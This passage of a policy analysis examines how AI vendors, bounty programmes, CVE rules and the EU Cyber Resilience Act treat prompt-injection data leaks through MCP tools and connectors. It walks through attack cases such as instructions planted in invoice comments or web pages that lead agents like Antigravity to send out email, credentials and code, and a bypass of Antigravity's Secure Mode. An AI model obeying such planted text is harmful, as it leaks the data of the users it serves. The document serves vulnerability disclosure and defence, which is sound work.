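Whether Microsoft controls the component explains more, but Microsoft applies this test selectively. It did not write the malicious email in EchoLeak and would not write a poisoned tool description, but it is responsible for how Copilot handles the email and how Copilot Studio handles the description. The difference is that someone at the customer approved the invoice tool, while nobody there approves an incoming email. Approval also explains the outcome of Tenable's report, in which the programmer was supposed to have decided whether to trust the folder.

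Microsoft's decisions are therefore most consistent with a rule that Microsoft is at fault for a leak if an outsider reaches someone else's data without passing through anything the customer specifically approved. This rule is close to the CVE rule on changes by authorised users, and in many cases it divides the work between Microsoft and its customers reasonably. It fits the June example poorly, because the finance department approved the tool before the developer changed its description. The customer had accepted the risk of the original tool, and only Microsoft's platform could have automatically noticed that the agent was now reading a different description.

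## What vendors' reporting programmes accept

Before reporting a leak, a researcher can check the vendor's disclosure policy. The policy lists the products and kinds of flaw the vendor wants reported, and it may offer payment for some flaws. Microsoft's terms for Copilot are detailed enough to exclude badly designed agents that users built themselves. Most AI vendors publish much less detail, and a researcher often can't tell in advance whether a leak through an MCP tool would count.

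### A study of 264 vendors

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) compared the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from nine product categories listed by the market-research company Gartner, including model providers, code assistants and data-science platforms, and counted each company once. They looked for policies on company websites, on bug-bounty platforms and in security.txt files, where websites publish instructions for reporting flaws.

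The researchers found 168 policy documents, some of which were just an email address and a few lines of text. They sorted the contents into 15 elements, such as eligible flaws and rewards, and looked more closely at the 48 vendors whose policies mentioned AI flaws. They divided the passages about AI into 422 units and labelled each by theme. Two researchers independently labelled the same 100 units and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). One of them labelled the rest.

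Of the 264 vendors, 36% had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. The table shows how often policies placed particular flaws in or out of scope.

| Flaw named in the policy | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Information disclosure | 7 | 2 |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
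| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Only 14 vendors, about 5% of those in the study, had policies that named prompt injection, and most of those policies accepted reports of it. The other vendors may still accept such reports. Piao and colleagues give the example of Cursor, a coding tool. Its policy did not mention AI flaws, but its makers had fixed one that let a prompt injection run code. The bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd also let researchers file reports under categories specific to language models, even when a vendor's policy does not mention them.

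The study covers what vendors published, not how they decided individual reports, and it could not examine private bounty programmes. Its sample includes the largest AI companies but provides little information about the independent developers who write many MCP servers. It also does not separate indirect injection from a user's own attempts to manipulate a model. Some of its dates are unreliable, since it gives both March and June 2020 for Asana's first mention of prompt injection. The data end in August 2025, before OpenAI, Google and Anthropic introduced the programmes described below.

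### One leak, two descriptions

A vendor that excludes prompt injection but accepts unauthorised data access could reject or accept the same leak depending on how a researcher describes it. For the invented Larkfield leak, the vendor could reject a report that the assistant follows instructions hidden in invoice comments, but accept a report that anyone who can comment on an invoice can obtain a customer's confidential email.

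Google's AI bounty programme, launched in October 2025, excludes prompt injection on its own but accepts it as a means of stealing data. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections are out of scope, while attacks that leak sensitive information without the user's approval are in scope. One of Google's examples of a qualifying flaw, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, is a prompt injection that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

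Classifying reports this way makes sense because some planted instructions do no harm, so a vendor can't tell from the technique alone whether there is a security problem. Piao and colleagues describe the view that a leak of sensitive data is a vulnerability whether the attacker used a prompt injection or a conventional database attack. The CVE rules are close to that view, because their criterion is security impact and they do not exclude particular techniques.

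However, the study's count for data access is weaker evidence than it looks. A vendor that accepts reports of "data access" may mean an ordinary error that shows one customer another customer's files. All nine vendors could accept such reports and still disagree about an assistant that leaked its own user's email. Describing the leak by its outcome makes the vendor more likely to assess it as a security problem, but the vendor can still blame the user's configuration.

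### The reasons vendors give for exclusions

The study also counted the reasons vendors gave for excluding AI flaws. Some of them fit a leak like Larkfield's much better than others.

| Reason | Count | Does it apply to the Larkfield leak? |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrated impact | 8 | No, because a stranger received confidential email |
| Expected model behaviour | 7 | Only to the model's part; nobody expected the email to go to a stranger |
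| Cannot be reproduced consistently | 5 | Possibly, depending on how often the attack works |
| Low risk | 4 | Depends on who can write comments and what the mailbox contains |
| Cannot be patched | 2 | Not to the host, which could show the recipient before sending |

Vendors wrote many of these exclusions with jailbreaks in mind. Google, for example, excluded jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session. That reason does not apply to indirect injection, where one person writes the instruction and another is harmed.

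The phrase in the study's title comes from Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which governed its AI reports in March 2025. Google defined an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Google had a separate channel for these risks because a security vulnerability has a loophole to fix, whereas abuse risks are "often inherent to product features". Google would usually want to keep the feature and limit its misuse. In one of its examples, an app lets people upload their contacts to find friends. Without a limit on lookups, a spammer could use the feature to build a large database of users.

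For leaks caused by planted text, Piao and colleagues went too far in taking such statements to suggest that AI vendors knowingly ship products they can never fix, or at least not directly. The same Google rules accepted reports of injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account, and of injections into tools whose responses drove decisions affecting the victim. Google paid up to $13,337 for abuse risks, depending on their probability and likely harm, so it had accepted that it should act on some risks that came with a feature.

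The Larkfield leak also fits the idea of an abuse risk quite well. Customers want both email reading and email sending, so removing either feature would be a poor fix. An approval step or a limit on recipients would keep both and make them harder to misuse.

### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

At the time of the study, OpenAI was among the vendors that sent AI issues to a separate, unpaid channel. It argued that model security issues did not suit bounties because they were "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". That changed on 25 March 2026, when OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty alongside its existing Security Bug Bounty. The new programme accepts reports of serious misuse or harm "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability".

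OpenAI's bug bounty programme for abuse and safety risks covers third-party prompt injection and data exfiltration, under a heading that names MCP. The attacker's text must reliably hijack a victim's agent and make it perform a harmful action or leak the user's sensitive information. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the programme also accepts flaws in connectors and MCP integrations that an attacker could use to cause material harm. According to DIGIT, this includes connections that someone can trick, misconfigure or bypass to reach data without authorisation.

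Besides fixing a vulnerability or calling the behaviour expected, OpenAI could now pay for a report and work on the problem without deciding whether it was a vulnerability. This spares researchers an argument about definitions and is an improvement on a reporting inbox that doesn't pay them. Google's abuse programme had already done something similar, though the March 2025 rules did not name MCP.

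OpenAI's announcement does not mention CVEs or advisories, so customers may not hear about a leak even if OpenAI pays for the report. A leak accepted into the safety programme may still meet the CVE definition, because the words "even if" also allow for reports that would qualify as security vulnerabilities.

### Which OpenAI programme gets the report

OpenAI's safety and security teams both assess submissions and may move a report between the two programmes "depending on scope and ownership". Issues that let users access data or functions beyond their permissions belong in the security programme.

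It is unclear whether OpenAI's safety or security programme would take a report of the Larkfield leak if the clerk had been using ChatGPT. The clerk and the assistant acting for the clerk both had permission to read the email. If OpenAI looked only at their permissions, the report would belong in the safety programme. But the stranger who wrote the comment had no permission to read Larkfield's email, so OpenAI could reasonably send the report to the security programme if it looked at what the stranger obtained.

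The choice of programme could affect the reward. The safety programme pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek, and the security programme up to $100,000, according to DIGIT. A typical researcher would lose less than the difference between those limits, since few flaws are likely to earn the maximum in either programme. Researchers still have a reason to explain exactly whose permissions the attack got around.

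Safety reports must also include clear steps that would address the issue. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes OpenAI explaining that it "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". A researcher who recommended making ChatGPT better at ignoring planted text might not meet this requirement. Recommending that ChatGPT show the recipient's address before it sends an email would be more likely to meet it, because OpenAI could build that. The CVE rules don't require such steps.

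Researchers testing MCP risks must respect third parties' terms of service and may use only their own test accounts as victims. These conditions protect companies that never agreed to take part. If the terms of Larkfield's supplier prohibited such tests, a researcher could not plant instructions in the supplier's real billing system, even to look for a flaw in ChatGPT.

A researcher can instead build a copy of the invoice server and attack that. This is safe for everyone else and shows how ChatGPT handles a malicious comment, but it can't show whether the supplier already filters comments or limits who can write them. The vendor could then object that the researcher had proved only that an artificial setup was insecure, even though the third party's terms had ruled out a more realistic test.

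### What the 50% condition leaves out

OpenAI requires that prompt injection and exfiltration attacks be reproducible at least 50% of the time. Suppose a planted comment makes the assistant leak email in 20% of independent attempts. That attack does not meet the condition. But an attacker who makes ten attempts will fail every time with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.107. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

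1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.893, or about 89%.

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, four attempts give the attacker a better than even chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8^4, or about 59%). A 20% success rate is realistic because it is close to the 19.6% average in the INFUSE tests of AI agents.

These figures assume each attempt is independent. Ten copies of the same comment in one conversation would probably tend to succeed or fail together, which would lower the 89%. An attacker can reduce this correlation by varying the wording or targeting different companies. If 1,000 customers' assistants each read one malicious comment, a 20% success rate means an expected 200 leaks, whether or not the attempts are independent.

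The condition does make reports easier to check. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that reports are hard to reproduce and assess because language models are probabilistic and their outputs vary with context. If an attack works 20% of the time, a vendor's employee who tries it five times has about a 33% chance of seeing no success. If it works 50% of the time, that chance falls to about 3%. A threshold therefore lets a small team test reports quickly and dismiss fewer real attacks by mistake.

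How often an attack works is a poor measure of its danger, though. An attack that works one time in five and exposes an entire mailbox is worse than one that always reveals a single harmless file name. OpenAI could keep its checks reliable by asking for more trials when the success rate is low, and then consider that rate alongside the damage.

The announcement is also unclear about what a researcher has to reproduce. It does not specify how many trials to run. In ten trials, an attack with a true success rate of 40% would reach five or more successes about 37% of the time, so a researcher could meet the threshold by luck. Nor does OpenAI specify whether several planted comments count as one attack. A researcher who planted four independent comments, each with a 20% chance of success, could count them as one attack that works 59% of the time.

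An attack's eligibility can also change with the model. If a new model reduced an attack's success rate from 60% to 30%, the attack would no longer qualify for this category of bounty, even though it could still leak data. The CVE rules set no minimum success rate, so the same drop would not by itself stop the flaw from counting as a vulnerability under those rules.

### Google's programme and the Antigravity reports

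*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program on 6 October 2025. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* says that AI reports previously fell under the abuse programme and that the change brought clearer rules on scope and rewards. According to SecurityWeek, a single panel now considers both the abuse and security reward tables and pays the higher amount. The label Google gives a report therefore has less effect on the researcher's reward.

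Google sets its rewards by product tier. It offers up to $15,000 for reports of sensitive data leaks from its flagship products, which include the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications, and from a second tier that includes AI Studio. The limit for other products is $10,000. The programme had paid out $350,000 by early 2026, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*.

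The published scope describes what happens to the victim's data and does not name MCP servers or third-party connectors. A leak through a connector could therefore qualify if the fault was in a Google product. Google might argue that the leak did not happen "without user approval" if the person had approved the connector or chosen to let it run without prompts. As in the Windsurf case, it would matter what the approval screen had shown.

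Different rules apply to a flaw in the third party's own server. A February 2025 version of Google's general bounty rules excludes tests of applications that customers run on Google Cloud. If Larkfield's supplier had hosted its invoice server there, a researcher would need the supplier's authorisation to test it and could not rely on Google's.

Google's response to reports about Antigravity, its code editor for AI agents, shows that a leak can fall within a reporting programme's scope and still earn no reward. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes hiding instructions in a web page about how to build some software. Antigravity's agent read the page and used its browser to send out credentials and private code. PromptArmor describes Google's approach as a disclaimer about existing risks.

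Willison notes that Google's bug bounty page listed data exfiltration through Antigravity's browser agent as a "known issue", which made it ineligible for a reward. Google was working on the problem. According to Rehberger's Embrace The Red post *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Google began publishing the list after researchers had started reporting issues. The issues he reported included Antigravity's lack of human approval for MCP tool calls.

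Bounty programmes normally do not pay twice for the same discovery. But, as with GitHub's reply to Guan, the vendor may have known about the flaw without telling users. The term "known issue" also does not show whether the vendor considered the flaw a vulnerability or an accepted risk. Google's work on a fix is some evidence that it did not expect users to accept this flaw permanently.

Google responded differently when Pillar Security found a way around Antigravity's Secure Mode, which was supposed to restrict what the agent could do. CyberScoop reports that an attacker could exploit the flaw with planted text to run their own code. Pillar reported it on 6 January 2026, and Google fixed it on 28 February and paid a bounty. This attack also used prompt injection, but it bypassed a specific protection that cautious users had relied on. Researchers could test whether that protection worked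 as Google had promised, as they could with GitHub's lockdown mode.

### Anthropic's programme since May 2026

Anthropic closed its unpaid disclosure programme on 7 May and directed all reports to its bounty programme (Anthropic, 2026). The closed programme's terms excluded systems run by third parties and "content issues with model prompts and responses". A December 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* also excluded third-party systems, even those on an Anthropic web address.

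Anthropic's bounty policy of 7 May 2026 neither repeats the third-party exclusion nor mentions MCP or connectors. Anthropic says the programme focuses on its infrastructure and code. The policy excludes issues with "model content and responses", such as jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, but does not list prompt injection among them. Researchers can email Anthropic about safety issues that the bounty excludes.

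A researcher reporting a leak through Claude would have a stronger case if they identified a fault in the application, such as a missing approval check. A report showing only that Claude followed instructions in a comment would look more like an excluded issue with the model's responses. Anthropic did pay Guan for an attack that began with planted text, but he also reported excessive access to tools and secrets.

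Other parts of the policy bear more directly on the line between a vulnerability and a documented risk:

- **Documentation.** If a report leads Anthropic to describe a security risk in its documentation, it may pay $100. Guan received the same sum after his report led to new security guidance and a small code change, although this version of the policy came later.
- **Fixes by third parties.** Anthropic may also pay $100 if it coordinates a fix that another company makes. This could cover a flaw in someone else's connector, but the policy doesn't promise that Anthropic will take on such a report.
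- **Automatic approval.** A Claude Code setting lets the agent edit files in the current folder without asking. Other programs may then run those files. Anthropic says this is the responsibility of the user who turned on the setting, and that it is not a vulnerability in Claude Code.
- **Approval prompts.** Anthropic welcomes reports of ways around Claude Code's prompts for running commands, but warns that it will probably close them as duplicates while it works on a broader fix.

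The rule on automatic approval is the clearest of these because it specifies the setting, the consequence and who is responsible before anyone files a report. That is much better than a general warning to trust only reputable servers, but users who read the product's help pages may never see a policy written for bug bounty hunters.

Anthropic also has a *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which researchers must apply to join and which requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The programme sends conventional technical flaws back to the responsible disclosure route, so it does not solve the problem of a leak that involves both the model's behaviour and the application's design.

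Anthropic's handling of connectors can raise questions unrelated to the model. When a connector does not specify which permissions it needs, Claude requests those published by the service's authorisation system, which Anthropic acknowledges may be broader than the connector needs. If an attack succeeded because of that extra access, a researcher could attribute it to a choice in Anthropic's code, even though another company had written the connector. Anthropic could answer that it had documented the behaviour and that the user had agreed to the permissions when signing in.

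### When the flaw is in someone else's server

When a leak involves several companies, the researcher may have to work out which programme is responsible before anyone assesses the flaw. The table compares the published terms for the assistants and the protocol. The last row is based on the Model Context Protocol project's security page, which covers the specification and the official developer kits.

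| Programme and date | Leak through a third-party tool | Flaw in the third party's own server |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Accepted if it meets the conditions on harm, reproducibility and remedies | Testing must follow the third party's terms |
| Google AI programme, October 2025 | Accepted if a Google product leaks sensitive data without approval | Not named; Google's general rules exclude customers' cloud applications |
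| Anthropic bounty, May 2026 | Not named; flaws in Anthropic's code can qualify | Possible $100 if Anthropic coordinates the fix |
| MCP project, undated | Accepted if the specification or an official kit is at fault | Outside the stated scope |

The MCP project accepts a narrow range of reports, covering token leaks, bypasses of access controls and coding errors in its official kits. If a flaw appears in one kit, its maintainers check the others so they can publish fixes and advisories together. The project does not promise to protect a host from a malicious local server, because a program the host has already started can run its own code. A flaw is still in scope if an attacker can reach it through a remote connection or use it to escape a sandbox.

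That distinction would have been useful in the OpenCode dispute, where Anomaly had placed both local and remote servers outside its trust boundary. The MCP project's terms apply only to its own software, but they show that a vendor can decline responsibility for malicious local servers without declining it for remote ones.

A server can also receive a CVE even if a reporting programme excludes it. The MCP project refuses vulnerability reports about its reference servers, but The Next Web reports three CVEs in Anthropic's Git MCP server for flaws that let attackers insert backdoors through the code repositories the server processed.

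Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on another firm's model either forward relevant reports to that firm or tell researchers which models they use and where to report flaws in them. The same advice would help with MCP, where the host's vendor often knows which server a session used and how to contact its developer. Anthropic already has rules for developers of servers in its directory, including a ban on software that transfers money. It could also require a working security contact.

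Without such arrangements, every programme could reject Larkfield's leak, even though each one's rules are reasonable. The assistant's vendor might send the researcher to the timber supplier because the comment came from the supplier's system. The supplier may have no security team, and could reply that its server returned the invoice correctly. The MCP project would find no error in its specification or kits, and nobody would be working on the missing approval step.

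## How the classification changes disclosure

Similar leaks have ended with a CVE, a small payment, a new paragraph of documentation or nothing. The table compares fifteen cases. A dash means public accounts do not mention the item, and the last column includes only what the vendor published.

| Case | Where the weakness lay | Who could change it | Vendor's label | Fix | CVE | Bounty | Vendor's public notice |
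|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's Chrome, iMessage and Notes extensions | Unescaped text | Anthropic | High-severity flaw | Yes | — | — | — |
| Calendar event in Claude Desktop | No check between calendar text and a command tool | Anthropic; users, through settings | Outside threat model | No | No | — | Statement to the press |
| Anthropic's Slack server | Link previews left on | Anthropic | None given | No | Yes, from VulnCheck | — | General archive notice |
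| GitHub's MCP server | Strangers' text and private code in one session | GitHub, hosts and users | None given | Partial, later | — | — | Announcements of new protections |
| Claude Code Security Review | Untrusted text beside secrets and tools | Anthropic; project owners | Critical, but not built to resist injection | Partial | No | $100 | Documentation only |
| Gemini CLI Action | Untrusted text beside secrets and tools | Google; project owners | None given | Partial | No | $1,337 | No |
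| Copilot agent on GitHub | Untrusted text beside secrets and tools | GitHub | Known design limitation | None announced | No | $500 | No |
| Claude Code and Hugging Face | Overly permissive list of sites | Anthropic | Vulnerability | Yes | Yes | — | CVE record |
| Official MCP developer kits | Kits run any configured command | MCP project; application developers | Expected behaviour | No | Only for applications | — | — |
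| Windsurf | Configuration change hidden from the user | Windsurf's makers | None given | None listed | Yes, from MITRE | — | — |
| OpenCode sign-in | Unescaped web address | Anomaly | Outside threat model | Yes | No | — | No |
| SearchLeak | Copilot's search page and Bing | Microsoft | Critical vulnerability | Yes | Yes | — | Advisory |
| Russell's Copilot reports | Weak input checks | Microsoft | No security boundary crossed | — | No | — | — |
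| Poisoned Copilot Studio tool (a scenario) | Changed tool description | Microsoft; the customer | Not a vulnerability in Copilot | No | No | — | Customer guidance |
| Kong's Konnect server | Unvalidated analytics data | Kong | Vulnerability | Yes | Yes | — | CVE record |

The vendor's classification is the best predictor of whether an issue received a CVE. Anthropic, Microsoft and Kong each accepted a vulnerability in a named product, and each product got a CVE. But Anthropic also confirmed the flaws in its extensions and rated the flaw in Security Review critical, and no CVE is known for either. The Slack and Windsurf CVEs came from outside organisations, although neither vendor had publicly accepted a vulnerability.

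CVEs were also more likely when an attack defeated a specific control, such as the Slack server's channel limit or Claude Code's tool restrictions. The Copilot agent on GitHub was an exception, because its secret filter failed and no CVE followed. Kong was also an exception, since a CVE was issued although Kong had not promised a comparable control.

Vendors tended to refuse responsibility when the user had approved the tool or changed a setting, as in the calendar, OpenCode and Copilot Studio cases. The Slack server is an exception, because an administrator had chosen to connect it.

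Whether users had to install an update and whether the vendor paid a bounty both ought to affect which reports get a CVE, but they explain very little. The OpenCode and SearchLeak rows show this for updates. All three known bounties went to reports that produced no CVE, but one researcher led all three, so the pattern may have more to do with his attack than with bounties.

Fifteen cases are too few for statistics, and researchers chose which ones to publish. The table omits any leak that a vendor fixed quietly and the researcher never wrote about.

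### A product vulnerability

New flaws are usually handled through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the supplier privately, and neither publishes until the supplier has had time to fix the problem. This agreed delay is called an embargo. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) traces the practice back about thirty years.

The supplier of the defective product receives the report. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) explains that a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) typically reserves an identifier when it accepts a report or confirms the flaw. The CNA publishes the record at disclosure, usually with a fix and an advisory. Some vendors do this on a fixed schedule, monthly for Microsoft and quarterly for Oracle.

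An embargo makes sense here because users don't yet have a fix to install. It ends when the fix is ready, or sooner if attackers find the flaw or someone publishes it. The supplier then warns its users, and scanners can search for the affected versions.

That search can be unreliable. At the CVE Program's July forum, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to match a flaw to the products it affects. The Windsurf record, for example, lists "n/a" for both vendor and product. For a hosted service such as Copilot, a scanner has nothing on the customer's computers to examine. The record can still prompt a security team to check its logs if the vendor gives the dates of the exposure.

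### A model-behaviour issue

If the vendor classifies the leak as a model vulnerability, the report goes to the company that trained the model, often through a safety channel instead of the security team.

An embargo that lasted until indirect injection was completely fixed might never end. *ACaM* (2026), which presents a tool for finding dangerous paths in agents' code, argues that indirect injection "remains open by construction". The general weakness is also already publicly known.

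It may still be worth keeping a particular attack private for a few weeks. The ACaM researchers reported all ten of their findings privately to the maintainers concerned. A host's vendor could use the delay to close the route the data leaves by, and the model's developer could train the next version against the technique. Because there may be no patch to wait for, the researcher and the developer should agree on a publication date at the start.

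Customers are unlikely to get a warning about an individual attack. A model developer may publish test results for a new model, but a company can't tell from an average success rate whether its own assistant can leak its email. Scanners also have no vulnerable version to look up. A tool like ACaM can instead search an agent's code for ways that untrusted text could reach a sensitive action. It raises false alarms, most often about agents that read internal files, and the agent's developer still has to choose a remedy.

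A leak blamed on the model may still qualify for a CVE. According to Zafran, the CVE Program's AI working group suggested early on that prompt injections should generally not qualify if they only get past a detector, but could if they expose personal data or create another classic weakness. Under that approach, a leak of someone's email would be eligible even if the model's mistake was essential to it.

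### A third-party server's flaw

This report goes to the server's author, who may be one person with no security team. If several authors have made the same mistake, each needs a separate report.

Independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported a flaw called server-side request forgery to the owners of affected MCP servers. The servers did not check where an address supplied by an agent led before sending a request to it, so an attacker who steered the agent could reach internal systems. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that five owners fixed their servers after hearing from him: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, a French government directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

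Google published an advisory and CVE-2026-14540, which covers versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of its server. A scanner can use that record to find old copies of Google's software, but not the same mistake in other software. JPMorgan had adapted its server from an Amazon project that did not fetch the caller's address, so a check of the original code would have found nothing wrong.

An embargo gives each server's owner time to prepare a fix, but attackers can learn from the first advisory what to look for in the remaining servers. Mohiuddin said in October that five US federal servers still had open findings. A single publication date for all owners would avoid this problem, but the slowest owner could then delay the warning for everyone.

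The server's author is responsible for notifying users, although the host's vendor may be better placed to do it because it can often see who has connected the server. Patching teams can look for a server installed on their own machines, but they usually can't tell which version of a remote server they are using.

Coordinated disclosure with a server's author doesn't work if the server is malicious, because the author is the attacker and an embargo would protect only them. The researcher should instead report the server to the directories that list it and the vendors whose hosts can block it, and should tell users immediately.

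### A documented integration risk

When a vendor classifies a leak as a documented integration risk, it closes the report. It has no reason to ask for secrecy, since by its own account the danger is already public. Anthropic called the behaviour of the MCP developer kits expected and, consistent with that, did not object to OX publishing its findings.

Users might still benefit from a short delay, because a working example is much more useful to an attacker than a general warning that tools can carry planted instructions. But if no fix is coming, customers also wait longer to learn which settings to change, so the vendor's refusal normally ends the embargo. A researcher can limit the harm by leaving out the exact text of the attack and explaining the protective settings.

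Most warnings come from the researcher and the press. Patching teams get no identifier or patch, so they have to look for risky combinations of connected servers, data the assistant can read, and actions that run without approval. Zafran advises companies to record these weaknesses in an internal register and treat them as real exposures.

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026), by researchers at a company that makes security technology for coding agents, describes a persistent gap between an agent's mandate and its authority, meaning that the agent's permissions let it do more than anyone asked of it. That gap can receive a CVE when the vendor's defaults created it. The paper cites CVE-2025-55284, in which an overly permissive default list let Claude Code read files and send data out without authorisation. Anthropic published an advisory for it in August 2025.

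### When each party points to another

All four routes depend on somebody having already decided who is responsible for the problem. In an MCP leak, the host's vendor, the model's developer, the server's author and the operator of the service the server connects to can each refer the researcher to one of the others.

A report may not contain enough information to settle this. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. AI developers told them that a useful report needs to state the model's version and how the person accessed it. Claude, for example, is available through a website, an API and other companies' products, such as Cursor. Most of the reporting systems asked only for the model's name. A report of an MCP leak also needs to identify the host, the server and the settings.

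Eight of the 12 systems coordinated in some form with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both. Researchers therefore often had to fill in several overlapping forms.

A fix in one host can also leave customers of other hosts exposed. If a host starts showing the recipient before it sends an email, its own customers are safer, but the server's author may never learn that strangers can plant instructions in the data.

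A coordination centre such as CERT/CC, based at Carnegie Mellon University, can contact everyone involved, pass on technical details and propose a common publication date. CERT/CC accepts reports about any company's product, whereas a vendor's programme covers only its own. It can also publish when there is no CVE. In 2019 it issued a note about a weakness that Skylight Cyber had found in Cylance's machine-learning malware detector. The weakness never received a CVE, according to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*.

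CERT/CC can't force a vendor to fix anything, though, and reporting to it takes more work. Its form has 13 required fields, compared with four on OpenAI's security form. Longpre and colleagues also found that AI researchers were less likely than software security experts to know that such centres exist.

CNAs of last resort do a narrower job. They assign CVEs when no other CNA covers the product, which can matter a great deal for a small MCP server. At the CVE Program's forum, Daniel Larson of CISA described the difficulties:

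- they may have to decide from incomplete technical information;
- they depend on suppliers to confirm how a product works, and overloaded suppliers may answer late;
- nobody may be clearly responsible for an abandoned project or a dependency;
- growing queues delay assignments, even as disclosure deadlines get shorter.

Other participants complained about scope conflicts between CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) and about well-written reports that ignored a product's threat model. A researcher who thinks a vendor's threat model is wrong should address it directly in the report, or the report may seem to ignore it too.

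A CVE record may describe only part of the problem, even when it is published quickly. Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys told the forum that CVE information should better show how weaknesses combine. That would help readers of the SearchLeak record, which describes one of three chained weaknesses.

### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software on the EU market. Most of its obligations apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*). Three days later, Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform for submitting reports was live.

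The Act defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. Unlike the CVE rules, the definition does not mention a security policy. It also has no exception for documented defaults or for attacks outside the vendor's threat model. "Susceptibility" seems broad enough to cover an assistant's tendency to follow planted instructions. A vendor could still argue that the weakness lay in the customer's combination of tools rather than in any one product, and the definition doesn't settle that.

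The duty to report applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a vulnerability without the system owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration on a test account would not count, so based on the published evidence, the attacks in the table would not have triggered the duty.

If a criminal did use one of them, the classification could influence what the manufacturer reported. A company that sincerely saw only an integration risk might conclude it had no vulnerability to report. But manufacturers must also report severe incidents affecting a product's security, whether or not they find a vulnerability. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data. The theft of confidential email through an assistant could easily fit that description.

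| Stage | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

These reports go to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and the CSIRT may tell them if the manufacturer doesn't do so in time. If the Act covered a vendor's product and the vendor knew that criminals were exploiting a flaw in it, the vendor could not legally repeat OpenCode's silent fix in the EU. The Act still allows embargoes, because a CSIRT can delay passing a report to its counterparts in other countries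 while the parties coordinate disclosure.

Whether the Act covers an assistant can depend on whether customers install it or use it in a browser. An application that people install is a product under the Act, together with any online processing that its manufacturer designed and that it needs to work. An installed assistant would therefore probably bring its maker's hosted model within the rules. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a law firm's summary of European Commission guidance, explains that software people only access remotely, such as a web application, is not a product under the Act. The same leak could thus be reportable under the Act if it came from an assistant's desktop version but not if it came from the browser version. A separate EU directive on network security applies to many cloud providers.

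If the host uses another company's model, the host's maker would generally not be responsible for that model under the Act, because the maker did not design it. The maker would also tend not to be responsible for a remote MCP server, since the customer doesn't install it.

Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers an open-source server depends mainly on whether someone makes money from it. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), which analyses the same guidance, says that free software is generally not on the market in the legal sense, but can be if it helps to monetise another product or service. A hobbyist's free MCP server would normally be exempt, but one that a company uses to earn money from its paid service might be covered. The guidance is not legally binding, so courts could draw the line elsewhere.

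Stewards, the organisations that give open-source projects lasting support, have lighter duties. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says they must report to the extent that they take part in developing the product.

The design rules that apply from December 2027 will make the "integration risk" label harder to defend. Products must then be secure for their intended purpose and under reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. According to Orrick, manufacturers can't judge risks by their own tolerance for them, and may have to change a product's design if other measures are not enough. "Outside our threat model" would be a weak answer if customers predictably connect a calendar and a command tool to the same assistant. Documentation will still help a manufacturer explain its product's remaining limits.

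A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a third-party component of its product will also have to tell the component's maintainer. This would require a host's vendor to pass on some of the reports it now closes. The rule fits a server that comes with the host better than one the user adds later, because the manufacturer has not built the added server into its product.

### Proposals for AI flaw reports

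Some researchers want a category alongside the CVE for problems that don't fit it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* proposed a list called Common Flaws and Exposures, and defined a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope of the model design". The list would include failures unrelated to security. The definition leaves a gap for MCP leaks, because a vendor could say that behaviour it had documented was no longer unexpected.

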